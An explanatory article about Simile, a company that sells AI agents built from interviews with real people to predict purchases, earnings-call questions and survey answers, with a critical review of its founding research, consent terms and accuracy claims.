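# Simile's commercial uses: predicting purchases, earnings-call questions and other human behavior

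## What is Simile, and what did it say it could predict?

Simile is a company in Palo Alto, California, that builds AI stand-ins for real people and charges businesses to question them. A retailer, for example, can ask thousands of stand-ins for its customers what they think of a new product, without going back to the customers. Joon Sung Park, the chief executive, founded the company in 2025 with Percy Liang, Michael Bernstein and Lainie Yallen, according to Preqin's *Simile AI, Inc*, an entry in a database for investors. Simile announced its launch and $100 million of funding on 12 February 2026. It promised to help businesses predict human behavior, from the products people buy to the questions financial analysts ask.

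The stand-ins are called agents. An agent here is a model of one particular person that answers questions as that person probably would, whereas in most writing about AI the word means software that carries out tasks for its user. Marlar and Ritter describe the method in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, written for the polling company Gallup, a partner of Simile. Real people sit for long interviews and fill in ordinary surveys, and the agent uses the relevant parts of that material to predict how the person would respond to something new. Investors and journalists also call these agents "digital twins", "agentic twins" or "generative agents". Bain Capital Ventures, one of Simile's investors, says in *The Human Layer of AI* that this link to a living individual distinguishes Simile's product from its rivals. It says most rivals give a general-purpose model a demographic profile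 and prompt it to answer as someone who fits that profile.

### From a virtual town to a company

Three of the four founders come from computer science at Stanford University, where Liang and Bernstein advised Park. Liang led the paper that introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Bernstein's field is human-computer interaction. Yallen has a business background and helped build up the companies Hebbia, Valence and TriplePlay.

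Park started from a design problem, as he explains in *Simulating Humans at Scale*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from June 2026. Someone building a social media platform can test the buttons and menus on a handful of users, but it is much harder to find out in advance how thousands of users will treat one another. The usual method is to release the platform and watch, and by then a bad design is already doing harm. In 2022 Park and his colleagues tried simulating the users instead, by filling a mock online forum with thousands of AI personas and reading what they posted.

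In a better-known experiment a year later, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents in a virtual town called Smallville and gave one the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve other agents heard about the party, and five of them came. The researchers then had 100 people rank answers to interview questions by how believable they were. The full agents' answers ranked above those of both stripped-down versions and human workers playing the same characters.

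An agent's answer is accurate if it matches what a particular person or population goes on to say or do. A business deciding what to stock needs this accuracy, and an answer can lack it even if an onlooker finds it believable for the character. Smallville could not test its agents' accuracy because its residents were invented, so there was no real behavior to compare with the agents'.

The Smallville paper also contains a warning that is slightly at odds with the company's later business. Park and colleagues, including Liang and Bernstein, wrote that agents should "never be a substitute for real human input" in studies and design work. They recommended agents for early prototypes, when participants are hard to gather, and for tests that would be risky to run on people. That advice was about fictional characters running on 2023 models, so it doesn't settle much about a product built from real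 interviews. But it does provide a standard, set by the founders themselves, for judging the company's marketing.

Outside interest led the researchers to turn their work into a business. Park told Sequoia Capital that social scientists wrote to ask whether they could run their experiments on the agents. Soon afterwards, he said, executives and board members of very large companies, some of whom had seen the demonstration on visits to Stanford, asked whether they could run their market surveys on them too. The team first wanted to know whether agents could match real individuals, so it built agents of 1,052 people. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes that study. Park says the study's results persuaded the founders that they had something good enough to sell.

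### The launch

Simile made no public announcements in its first months. It spent seven of those months developing its model, according to Observer's *Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy Back a New A.I. Use Case* (2026). The $100 million it then announced was a Series A, a start-up's first large funding round. Index Ventures led the round. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Simile, lists the other investors: the funds Hanabi, A* and Bain Capital Ventures, and individuals including Andrej Karpathy, Fei-Fei Li, Adam D'Angelo, Guillermo Rauch and Scott Belsky. Simile did not disclose the valuation. In July 2026 it raised another $200 million at a stated valuation of $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (2026).

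Two investors on the February list, Karpathy and Li, drew most of the press attention. Karpathy co-founded OpenAI, and Li is best known for ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that drove much of the progress in computer vision. Karpathy's stated reason for investing is that a chatbot answers in a single, consistent personality even though it learned from text by an enormous number of people, and Karpathy would like to see someone use that variety to simulate a population. But both investors were already close to the founders. Li co-directs a Stanford institute and supervised Karpathy's doctorate, and Bernstein and Karpathy both worked on ImageNet.

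Index Ventures, the lead investor, based its case on the team and on demand. Its *Life, the Universe, and Simile* reports that very large companies in different industries and countries had described the same need, and that the firm's partner on the deal had not felt such "market pull" since the early days of Wiz, a security company. This is decent evidence that big companies want what Simile offers, but little evidence about whether its predictions come true. Index had also just bought shares in Simile, which gave it good reason to sound enthusiastic.

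### Why companies pay to ask people things

That demand is easy to understand, because a failed launch costs far more than a survey. Changing a product is expensive once a company has manufactured it, booked the advertising and cleared the shelf space, so the company asks potential customers beforehand and adjusts the product to what they say. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) says such research is slow and expensive, especially when the audience is hard to reach. For example, a young software firm that sells to executives at the largest corporations will struggle to get even a few of them to comment on a prototype.

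The industry's standard tools for this include focus groups and panels. In a focus group, a moderator leads a small number of people through a discussion. A panel is a larger group that a research company recruits to answer surveys repeatedly, so it doesn't have to find new respondents for every study. Gallup recruits its American panel by random selection so that the answers can represent the whole country. A simulated panel uses agents in place of people. Gallup uses the term "agent bank" for a collection of agents that specializes in one topic.

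A concept test shows people a product idea, message or design before launch and records their reactions. Park told Sequoia Capital that customers usually start with concrete problems, and that concept testing is a big, very straightforward one. Companies today test perhaps five or ten ideas at most. He asked what they might do if they could test a thousand ideas on a thousand different groups at once.

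His interviewer, Sonya Huang, raised the obvious alternative of running a thousand Facebook advertisements and counting the clicks. Park replied that only certain kinds of people respond to online experiments, whereas Simile recruits a representative set, and that a simulation can include any number of people. The reply has some merit, but a click records what a person did, while an agent's answer is a forecast of what a person would say or do. The size and representativeness of a simulation are therefore useful only if its forecasts are accurate.

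Simile also gets requests to simulate earnings calls. Four times a year, the executives of a listed company present its results by telephone or webcast and then take questions from analysts, who study the company for banks and investment firms. Companies prepare for these questions because an awkward answer can move the share price. Park said the requests surprised him at first but have turned out to be common. Simulating a call differs from a concept test because Simile has to anticipate a handful of professionals who are reacting to the executives and to one another, rather than estimate the spread of opinion among many shoppers who never meet.

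### The uses named in February 2026

Bloomberg reported on 12 February that Simile wanted to help companies predict which products consumers might buy and which questions analysts might ask on earnings calls, according to PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $100 Million for AI That Aims to Predict Human Behavior*. Most later coverage repeated these two uses. In its own announcement, *The Simulation Company*, Simile wrote that leading companies already used its system to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcomes of litigation and test policy changes. It named no customer for any of these uses and did not say whether "policy" meant government policy or a company's own.

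On its home page, Simile advertised uses closer to ordinary market research: testing concepts, reaching niche populations, comparing customer segments, and identifying objections before a costly launch. Journalists described a few others. The table lists each use with the real-world event that would show whether a prediction was right.

| Use | Who named it | What would show a prediction to be right |
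|---|---|---|
| Which products consumers buy | Bloomberg, as relayed by PYMNTS | Later purchases |
| Which products a store should stock and display | Simile, speaking of the pharmacy chain CVS Health, as relayed by PYMNTS | Sales in the stores |
| Questions on an earnings call | Bloomberg, as relayed by PYMNTS; Simile as "rehearsal" | The transcript of the call |
| Outcomes of litigation | Simile; Observer | A verdict or settlement |
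| Effects of a policy change | Simile | How people respond once the policy is in force |
| Changes to a user interface | SiliconANGLE | What users do with the new version |
| Simulated focus groups and polling panels | Observer | What real people answer to the same questions |
| Concept tests | Simile | What real people say when they see the concept |

The right-hand column shows the range of outcomes that "predict" covers. An analyst's question is on the record within hours. A lawsuit may take years and then settle on unpublished terms, and because each case happens only once, telling skill from luck would take many forecasts. The difference between the first row and the last matters most for Simile's main business. Both concern products, but a concept test measures what people say about a product, and people do not always buy what they say they would, so an agent that reproduced survey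 answers perfectly could still forecast sales poorly.

Simile's ambitions went beyond these uses. In its announcement, it said it had built "the first AI simulation of society" and was developing a foundation model to predict human behavior in any situation. Observer reported that Simile also hoped eventually to simulate all of the world's roughly eight billion people. At the time, its data came from hundreds of thousands of people.

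### Advertised, confirmed and measured

Accounts of Simile tend to confuse what the company offers, what its customers do with the product, and how well the product works. These should be kept separate. In February 2026, for example, Simile advertised litigation forecasting as a use of its product, but the evidence that anyone was paying for it was the company's own word.

A named customer's confirmation is better evidence. On the home page, Andrew Crocco, head of user research at the financial company Wealthfront, says that conversations with simulated customers help his team spot subjects for further research. This shows that Wealthfront uses the product and finds it helpful, but not whether the simulated customers were right. Simile also chose which testimonials to print, and some describe intentions, such as the drinks maker Suntory's "goal" of bringing products to market faster. Simile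 printed six testimonials around the time of the launch. All of them concern understanding customers or developing and testing things for them, and none mentions an earnings call, a lawsuit or a forecast that someone later compared with sales.

A measured result requires someone to compare the agents' answers with what real people said or did and report the difference. Gallup has begun doing this with agents built from about 1,000 members of its panel. Marlar and Ritter report that on the questions Gallup tried, especially those closely related to the subjects of the original interviews, the distribution of simulated answers was close enough to that of human answers to justify continuing. The finding is cautious, and Gallup is Simile's partner but has its own reputation to protect. It also matters who does the measuring, and The Next Web pointed out in July that the accuracy figures in circulation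 were Simile's own.

On the day of the launch, SiliconANGLE reported that Park had told Bloomberg the model correctly forecast eight out of ten analyst questions on a call. The figure alone is closer to an advertisement than to a result, because outsiders can't check it unless Simile releases the questions the model produced, the questions the analysts asked, and the rule for deciding when two differently worded questions count as the same.

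## How does Simile turn real people into agents a company can question?

A project starts when a client tells Simile which people it wants to understand. A company that sells food across the United States may want to understand the general population, while another client may be interested in Californians in their twenties and thirties. Park gave the second example in *Simulation*, an August 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast. Simile finds real people who fit the description, collects data from them, builds an agent of each person and loads the agents into a web product where the client's staff can question them.

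### Recruiting the people

Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile recruits participants through outside vendors and Gallup. By August 2026, Simile was collecting data from tens of thousands of people a week, and its partners' panels gave it access to tens of millions worldwide. Participants consent and receive an incentive.

Simile needs many agents because clients filter them into smaller groups. If Simile had agents of 1,000 people from across the country, only a few dozen would represent Californians in their twenties and thirties. Park said clients want large samples more for this reason than for statistical precision.

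Size doesn't make a sample representative, though. The best public record of how the founders recruit is their study of 1,052 people, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired a recruitment firm to fill quotas for age, race, region, education and other traits. They first called the result a representative sample, but in a November 2026 revision they call it a "nonprobability quota sample". The new term is more accurate because everyone in the sample had already signed up to answer surveys online, and the quotas only made the mix resemble the country's. Such a sample can have the right number of older women from the Midwest and still contain too many people with spare time. Gallup's random selection reduces this problem. Park mentions both vendors and Gallup but doesn't say how many of Simile's participants come from each.

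### What Simile collects

Simile asks people open questions, starting with the story of their life, and may then ask about their childhood, their first love or a hard decision. Park argues that nobody could guess such details from a person's age and income, and that these details help connect what people say with what they do. Simile uses ordinary surveys for opinions on particular subjects, because people can answer many survey questions quickly.

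Many clients already hold records of behavior, such as purchases, which show how often people actually do things. In June 2026 Park said Simile and its clients were still discussing how to use these records responsibly, and gave CVS Health's 90 million customers as an example. By August he was saying that some clients gave Simile a glimpse of how their users behave.

Purchase records are poor evidence of what causes people to buy. If people who received a coupon bought more shampoo, the coupon may have worked, or the shop may have sent it to people who were about to buy shampoo anyway. A randomized controlled trial rules out the second explanation because chance decides who gets the coupon. Park thinks trials may be the most important data. Executives who hear that sales will fall in two quarters want to know what to change, and they can learn that only from data about causes. Simile has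 a large collection of past trials, including pricing studies, and also runs its own. In some of its own trials, participants shop in an online store and receive what they buy.

The founders' original interviews took two hours. Park now speaks of learning what matters about a person in, say, 15 minutes. Simile is training an AI interviewer to learn as much as possible in as little time as possible, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The published evidence doesn't quite cover interviews that short. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, the agents lost only some of their accuracy. But that left about 24 minutes of talk, taken from every part of a long conversation, and people may open up less in a short one.

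### From a transcript to an answer

Each agent in the 1,052-person study was based on an interview with a participant. An AI interviewer followed a script of 99 questions from the American Voices Project, a sociological study of life in the United States. After each reply, a language model decided whether to move on or ask a follow-up, and it asked about 82 follow-ups in an average interview. For each decision, it used its short notes on the participant and the last 5,000 characters of the transcript. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

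The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the transcript in the roles of psychologist, behavioral economist, political scientist and demographer. In each role it wrote up to 20 observations, including some the participant had never stated outright. For example, one man loved traveling for work and complained about an overprotective mother, and the model, in its role as psychologist, inferred that he valued his independence.

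When a new survey question arrived, the system answered it in four steps:

1. GPT-4o decided which of the four experts suited the question best and retrieved that expert's notes.
2. It received the whole transcript, the notes, and the question with its answer options.
3. It described the kind of person who would choose each option, and reasoned about why this participant might choose it.
4. It weighed the options against one another and predicted an answer.

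When the answer was a number, the model evaluated the two ends of the range instead of separate options. In experiments with several stages, the prompt also listed what the agent had already seen and done.

The revised paper uses a simpler method, without the expert notes and written-out reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic, receives the transcript and up to four questions in a single prompt, with instructions to answer as the person would. In both versions, the agent is a file about a person plus instructions to a general-purpose model, and nobody retrains the model for each participant.

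Simile's early product seems to have worked similarly. On a public page from March 2025, Simile showed an agent as a fact sheet and a description of how the interviewee talks, with sample replies. The fact sheet has well over a hundred entries, on subjects including family, health, politics and monthly spending. It is unclear whether this agent represents a real person.

### Why Simile trains its own models

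Simile trains models as well as prompting them because Park thinks prompting works only when a model already knows how people behave in a given setting. Otherwise, someone has to change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. He thinks general models have two shortcomings. They learned mostly from the web, where people describe themselves more than they reveal what they do, and AI companies then train them to give correct, rational answers. For example, when Park was at Stanford, he often walked about 40 minutes home because it helped him think, but he expects a general model would have called him an Uber.

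Simile takes an existing model and trains it further on human data. It still uses the leading general models for other work, such as planning research.

Park told Latent Space that general models score around 50 to 60 percent on the general population and sometimes only 20 or 30 percent on niche groups and topics, compared with the 85 percent that gets customers excited. He didn't explain what these percentages measure. The 85 percent in the founders' own study came from GPT-4o, a general model, with an interview in its prompt. That result shows how well a general model can do with a good interview, but it isn't evidence for training a specialized one.

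Research on simulated experiments offers a better argument for training. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models predicted how an experimental treatment would change people's answers. The models exaggerated the effect by a factor of two to ten, and they got the direction of a significant effect wrong in 10 to 32 percent of cases. A client comparing two advertisements would care about both errors.

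### Populations and individuals

Park said Simile always trains both a population-level model, which receives a description of a group, and an individual-level model, which receives a description of one person. Both also receive the stimulus, which is the question, message or product people react to.

One model can't easily predict both individual choices and totals. Suppose 60 percent of a shop's customers would buy a new drink, and nothing in the data shows which ones. The best guess for each customer is "yes", which is right 60 percent of the time, but guessing "yes" for everyone puts the total at 100 percent. A model that predicts "yes" for a random 60 percent of customers gets the total right, but it is right about individual customers only 52 percent of the time. A company deciding how many bottles to order needs the right total, while one that wants to interview a particular kind of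 customer needs agents that are right about individuals.

### The study of 210 experiments

Kolluri and Wu's paper, co-authored with Park and Bernstein, is the founders' main public test of training. Park told Latent Space that its data came from the Open Science Framework, a site where scientists register their hypotheses before an experiment so that they can't change them afterwards to fit the results. According to the paper, the data came from a narrower source, Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, a US National Science Foundation program that offers peer-reviewed experiments on nationally representative samples. Both may be true, since scientists can post the same study in more than one place.

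The researchers used this source to assemble SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers that 400,491 people gave in 210 experiments. Each record contains a participant's demographic details, the version of the experiment they saw (the "condition"), a question and the answer. In one example, a 42-year-old conservative woman reads a headline about how few young Americans have savings, then rates her worry about the economy from 1 to 7. The model receives everything except the rating, which it has to predict. The data contain no interviews, so the model cannot distinguish between two people with the same demographic details.

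The researchers started with two fairly small models, Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (14 billion). They trained them on 170 experiments and tested them on the other 40, using three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the participant's real answer.
- A variant adds an explanation of each answer, which GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the answer.
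- Direct preference optimization pairs the participant's real answer with a different answer from someone else in the same condition, and trains the model to prefer the real one.

For comparison, they prompted GPT-4o and the untrained models in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason first, and with five example answers to a similar question.

The researchers scored predictions for individuals and groups separately. For individuals, accuracy is 100 percent minus the average error as a share of the scale. If a model predicts 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the person chose 4, the error is one-sixth of the scale and the model scores 83 percent. For groups, they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the predicted answers would have to move to match the real distribution. Every scale was converted to run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 0.15 is about 0.9 points on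 a seven-point scale.

| Method, tested on 40 new experiments | Accuracy for individuals (%) | Distance from real distribution (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing evenly across the scale | 61.2 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 72.9 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o, with five examples | 73.2 | 0.161 |
| Llama, untrained | 70.3 | 0.219 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 69.1 | 0.153 |
| Llama, preference optimization | 72.6 | 0.185 |
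| Qwen, untrained | 72.9 | 0.205 |
| Qwen, told to reason first | 72.7 | 0.166 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 69.5 | 0.151 |
| Qwen, preference optimization | 74.0 | 0.181 |
| Human answers, resampled | – | 0.125 |

The last row is a practical limit. Each experiment had a limited number of participants, so even a random resample of their own answers differs from the original by 0.125.

When prompted directly, the untrained models predicted groups no better than guessing evenly across the scale. Supervised fine-tuning brought both models much closer to the limit but made them slightly worse at predicting individuals, for the reason in the drink example. Preference optimization gave the most accurate predictions for individuals, but beat GPT-4o by only about one percentage point.

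The paper's headline figure is that the trained Qwen beats GPT-4o, prompted directly, by 13 percent on distance. The lead shrinks to about 6 percent when GPT-4o is given five examples. Asking the untrained Qwen to reason first achieved more than two-thirds of the improvement that training did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the study can't show whether small trained models would still beat the best general models of late 2026.

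Results were much better when the model had been trained on part of the same experiment. When Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama on three-quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest, the distance fell from 0.219 to 0.063, a 71 percent improvement and well below the limit of 0.090 for that test. When they held back questions instead of conditions, it fell by 49 percent, to 0.114. This suggests that a company could sensibly test 20 messages on real people, then use the model to estimate the reaction to the next five.

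However, many treatments barely change people's answers, so a model that has seen how people answer a question under most conditions can score well by predicting roughly the same answers under a new one. The distance score does not directly measure whether the model correctly predicts the difference between two conditions. The study therefore does not show whether training corrects the exaggerated effects that made it seem necessary.

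The researchers also tested how many participants a pilot study needs. Preference optimization on data from 10 percent of an experiment's participants raised accuracy for the others from 71 to 75 percent, and more data added little. Kolluri and colleagues attribute this plateau to the small size of their models. Park has since reported early signs that Simile's models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but neither of his 2026 interviews includes a curve showing this improvement.

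Training also made the models somewhat fairer. The gap between the demographic groups that Llama predicted best and worst shrank by 10.6 percent. All the data come from Americans answering yes-or-no questions or choosing a point on a scale, so the results don't cover other countries or open-ended answers.

The team released the data and the models to the public, and Park says Simile doesn't sell this model. The data may have been used commercially anyway. CVS Health says in a white paper that its simulations are based on 2.9 million "consented responses" from more than 400,000 participants in over 200 behavioral scenarios. All three figures match SocSci210. If this is the same dataset, those 400,000 people took part in academic experiments and gave about seven answers each, which is far too little to build a detailed agent of anyone. Simile says the CVS Health agents also draw on interviews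 and past choices, and in Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'*, a CVS Health executive described moderated interviews with participants. Perhaps the big dataset trained a general model of behavior and a smaller group of people were interviewed.

### Putting a question to the agents

The clearest public explanation of how the product works internally is a guide for programmers that Simile published in 2025, before its launch. The software has two basic objects, agents and populations. An agent can belong to several populations, so a student in Philadelphia could be in one for students and another for the city's residents. The programmer draws a random sample from a population and asks each agent in the sample the same question.

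An agent can give three types of answer: a choice from a list, a number within a range, or a line of conversation. A snack company with two new flavors might use the first two like this:

```python
sample = simile.Population.get_sub_population(snack_buyers, n=200)

for person in sample:
    flavor = simile.Agent.generate_response(
        person["agent_id"], "categorical",
        {"question": "Which would you pick?",
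         "options": ["Sea salt", "Chili", "Neither"]})
    price = simile.Agent.generate_response(
        person["agent_id"], "numerical",
        {"question": "Most you would pay, in dollars?",
         "range": [0, 10]})
```

The program samples 200 agents and collects a flavor and a price from each. The company can count the flavors and look at the spread of prices. If many agents choose "Neither", the company can pick one of them and use the chat type to ask why. It sends the conversation so far, with some background, and the agent writes the next reply.

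The guide leaves the programmer to choose the right population and a sensible sample size, and to phrase the question neutrally, as in any survey. A badly worded question will produce misleading answers from agents, as it would from people.

Most clients now use the web product. They describe the people they want to hear from, which filters the agents, and then supply what Park calls an environment. This can be a set of survey questions, an image, a comparison of two designs or a behavioral experiment. Agents can also click through a mock-up of an app, or use a website for a while if given its address.

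Using a website is harder to simulate than answering a survey, because each click determines what the agent sees next and an early mistake can lead it to pages the real person wouldn't visit. The 1,052-person study tested agents on surveys, economic games and short experiments that the researchers could present as text, so it doesn't show how well agents simulate a person using a website.

### What participants agree to

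The consent terms for the 1,052-person study are public. The researchers spent more than six months working with their university's ethics board, partly because a life story is hard to make anonymous. They told participants they would use the data to build AI models of how each person might behave, and that other researchers might get access for academic purposes only. They replaced names with pseudonyms but warned that this could not guarantee anonymity, and that future models might infer more from the interviews than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, and the researchers promise to honor deletion requests for 25 years. Participants received $60 for the first session and $30 for a second one two weeks later, plus up to $10 per session from the economic games.

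Those terms rule out simply selling access to the 1,052 agents, so Simile needs its own participants. Much less is public about what they agree to. Park told Latent Space that Simile invites people to join a community, share data and "have themselves represented in different forms". Simile promises consent, privacy-preserving methods and safeguards against misuse in *Announcing our $100M Series A*. These statements don't cover how much Simile pays, whether participants learn which companies question their agents, or whether an agent is deleted when the person it represents withdraws.

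These details matter because Simile reuses the same agents across studies. Someone who tells Simile their life story can't know whether a company will later ask their agent about loans, medicines or private schools. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a May 2025 Stanford HAI policy brief by the researchers behind the 1,052-person study, calls for monitoring and consent mechanisms to limit the risks of agents that hold sensitive data and can mimic a person's behavior.

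Reused agents also go out of date. Park argues that much of what Simile learns about a person lasts, such as their tolerance for risk, but concedes that the number of times they visited CVS last week does not. Many commercial questions fall in between. A shopper's loyalty to a brand may survive for years or end with one price rise, and an agent built before the price rise has no information about it unless the client mentions it in the question. A newer language model doesn't solve this. The revised 1,052-person study ran a 2026 model on interviews from the summer of 2024, which couldn't include anything the participants had changed their minds about since.

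Gallup plans to measure how quickly predictions get worse when nobody updates the agents, according to Marlar and Ritter. It will also test how much accuracy drops as questions move away from the original interview topics, and how much it improves with more information about each person. Without these results, a client can't tell whether a year-old agent is still accurate enough or whether Simile should interview the person again.

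## How accurate are the agents, and who has checked?

The accuracy figure most often cited for Simile is 85 percent. It comes from the founders' study of 1,052 people, which tested an academic prototype rather than the product Simile sells. The company has since quoted other percentages, and outside researchers have tested similar agents they built themselves.

### The test behind the 85 percent

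After their interviews, the participants answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Park and colleagues then put the same questions to the agents, which had access only to the interviews. The researchers had preregistered their measures and main analyses.

The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes on subjects such as race, religion and gender roles. The questions had between three and four answer options on average, so random guessing would get about 27 percent right.

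The agents chose the participant's answer 68.85 percent of the time. The participants themselves weren't perfectly consistent either. When they took the survey again, they repeated their own earlier answer 81.25 percent of the time. Normalized accuracy divides the agents' rate by the participants' rate:

68.85% ÷ 81.25% = 0.85

A typical agent answered 69% of the questions correctly, and it did not get 85% right on any version of the test.

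Dividing is reasonable because people may answer some questions almost at random, and it would be unfair to count all of those unpredictable answers against the agent. But dividing also makes the score harder to interpret. An agent that matched only 51 answers out of 100 would also score 85 percent if the person repeated only 60 of them. Random guessing would score about 33 percent, so the scale doesn't start at zero.

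Normalized accuracy can exceed 100 percent. Suppose someone would answer "yes" to a question four times out of five, depending on their mood. If asked twice, they will give the same answer 68 percent of the time. An agent that always says "yes" will match them 80 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 80 divided by 68, or 118 percent.

Park and colleagues also tested agents built without the interviews. Agents based on a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 percent, and agents based on a short paragraph the participant wrote about themselves scored 70 percent, compared with 85 percent for the interview-based agents. In raw terms, the interviews raised the number of correct answers from about 58 in 100 to 69. This improvement supports Simile's practice of collecting data from individuals, but a general-purpose model given four facts about a person could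 already achieve most of the 85 percent.

### Where the prototype did worse

The other tests went less well. On a standard personality questionnaire, Park and colleagues measured the correlation between the agents' scores and the participants', where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they are unrelated. After the same kind of adjustment for people's consistency, the interview agents reached a correlation of 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 for agents given one paragraph.

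Behavior in economic games was even harder to predict. In the dictator game, for example, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. For the games, the interview agents' adjusted correlation was 0.66, and their average error was no smaller than that of agents given only demographic details. The games were the part of the study most like shopping, because participants' choices cost them money.

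The five experiments were randomized trials. One tested whether people judge a harm more severely when they think someone intended it. The human participants showed the effect being tested in four of the five experiments, and the agents showed it in the same four. However, the effects were much larger among the agents. In one experiment on trust, the difference between groups was 0.33 standard deviations among people and 2.97 among the agents.

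The revised paper repeats the tests with the newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It also adds agents that received a participant's interview and survey answers, except the answers the agents had to predict.

| Test in the revised study | Demographics only | Interview | Interview and survey | People two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude survey: answers matched (%) | 61 | 69 | 73 | 80 |
| Personality: average error on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
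| Economic games: average error on a scale of 0 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Experiments: median exaggeration of effects | 8.2 times | 5.2 times | 4.9 times | – |

More information about a person improved the agents' predictions of attitudes and personality, but not of choices in economic games. Even with two-hour interviews to draw on, the agents did no better in the games than predicting the average choice for every participant, which would have given an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues attribute this to the agents playing too rationally. They suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

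With the newer model, the interview agents' match rate on the attitude survey rose only from 68.85 to 69.4 percent. The two tests differ slightly because the revision drops 27 questions that resembled others in the study. Still, the result fits Park's claim to Sequoia Capital that general models have more or less stopped getting better at simulating people. Adding survey answers improved accuracy more than replacing a 2024 model with a 2026 one.

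The 2024 version reported that interviews made accuracy more even across racial and ideological groups, but this finding did not recur with the newer model. Interviews alone did not significantly change the accuracy gap between ideological groups, and the gap between racial groups was 1.8 percentage points wider than with demographics alone. Interviews and surveys together did narrow the ideological gap, from 7.9 points to 5.2.

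The people who ran this study have a stake in its results, since the team included Simile's three founders from Stanford and Robb Willer, a sociologist who holds equity in the company. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterwards. The revision makes the weaknesses much easier to see than the original did, and they have published their code. In a May 2025 policy brief for Stanford HAI, they wrote that current designs "must cover some distance before their use is reliable."

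### From individuals to populations

Simile uses total variation distance for clients who need accurate totals more than accurate predictions of individuals. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common.

Suppose 50 percent of real customers like a product, 30 percent are neutral and 20 percent dislike it, while the agents split 60, 25 and 15. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, which add up to 20. Half of that is 10 points, or 0.10, which means one agent in ten would have to change its answer for the percentages to match.

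Park told Sequoia Capital that Simile calculates this distance for its customers' quantitative uses, and considers anything below about 0.15 "quite strong evidence" for a decision. He compares the threshold to p < 0.05, a convention that scientists also had to agree on. Both thresholds are judgments, and whether 0.15 is good enough depends on how closely matched the options are.

For example, if 52 percent of customers prefer a blue package and 48 percent a green one, but 44 percent of the agents choose blue and 56 percent choose green, each share is off by 8 points and the distance is 0.08. The simulation passes easily, even though it picks the less popular package. With two options, a distance below 0.15 guarantees the right winner only if the winner's real lead is at least 30 points, which most companies could spot without a simulation.

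Another way to judge the threshold is to ask how many randomly sampled people would do as well. On an evenly split question with two answers, a random sample of eight people misses the true split by 0.14 on average, and a sample of 1,000 misses it by about 0.013. The threshold is somewhat stricter when there are more options, because random samples then miss by more. With five equally popular answers, it takes almost 30 people to bring the average error down to 0.15. But 0.15 is the worst result Simile would accept, and its simulations may usually do much better, so a client would learn more from the typical distance.

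The distance also does not depend on the order of the answers. A simulation that moves a tenth of customers from "love it" to "like it" gets the same score as one that moves them from "love it" to "hate it".

General models can do much better than 0.15 on some opinion surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a distance of 0.061 for Claude Opus 5.5 with a few examples in its prompt. A specialized model that runs on a laptop did equally well, without interviews. On a related test, using the national figure as the prediction gave a distance of 0.056. A score under 0.15 is therefore weak evidence that interviewing people was worthwhile, unless Simile shows what a simpler method would have scored.

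### The company's later figures

In August 2026, Latent Space introduced its interview with Park by crediting Simile with "85–99% accuracy vs human focus groups." The introduction gives no method for calculating this figure. A focus group produces a conversation among a few people, so scoring agents against one requires a rule for what counts as agreement. If the agents were actually compared with surveys, the figure could be normalized accuracy or one minus the total variation distance, since a distance of 0.15 means that the two distributions of answers overlap by 85 percent.

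| Figure | What it describes | Measure | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | The founders' prototype | Normalized accuracy on the General Social Survey | The 1,052-person study |
| Distance below 0.15 | The level Simile considers good enough | Total variation distance | None; it is a target |
| 85–99% | Simile's simulations | Not stated | None named |
| 50–60% | General models on the general population | Not stated | None named |
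| 20–30% | General models on some niche groups and topics | Not stated | None named |

The top of the 85–99 percent range is hard to interpret under any of these measures. If 99 percent means a distance of 0.01, the agents came closer to the human survey than a second human survey usually would. Two random samples of 1,000 people, asked the same evenly split question, differ by almost 2 percentage points on average. A simulation can score 0.01 on a particular question, but the result would be partly luck.

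Park's figure of 50 to 60 percent for general models predicting the general population is close to the raw score of the founders' demographic agents, which matched about 58 percent of answers in 2024 and 61 percent in the revision. If that is the source, it shouldn't be compared with the 85 percent, which is normalized. The like-for-like comparison from 2024 is 58 against 69 percent raw, or 71 against 85 percent normalized. Park's 20 to 30 percent for niche groups can't be the same measure on similar questions, because random guessing would do about as well. Park may have had harder questions or stricter scoring in mind.

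CVS Health, a Simile partner, quotes an accuracy figure for its agents. Gallup, another partner, is comparing agents with members of its panel.

### Can Simile tell when a simulation is wrong?

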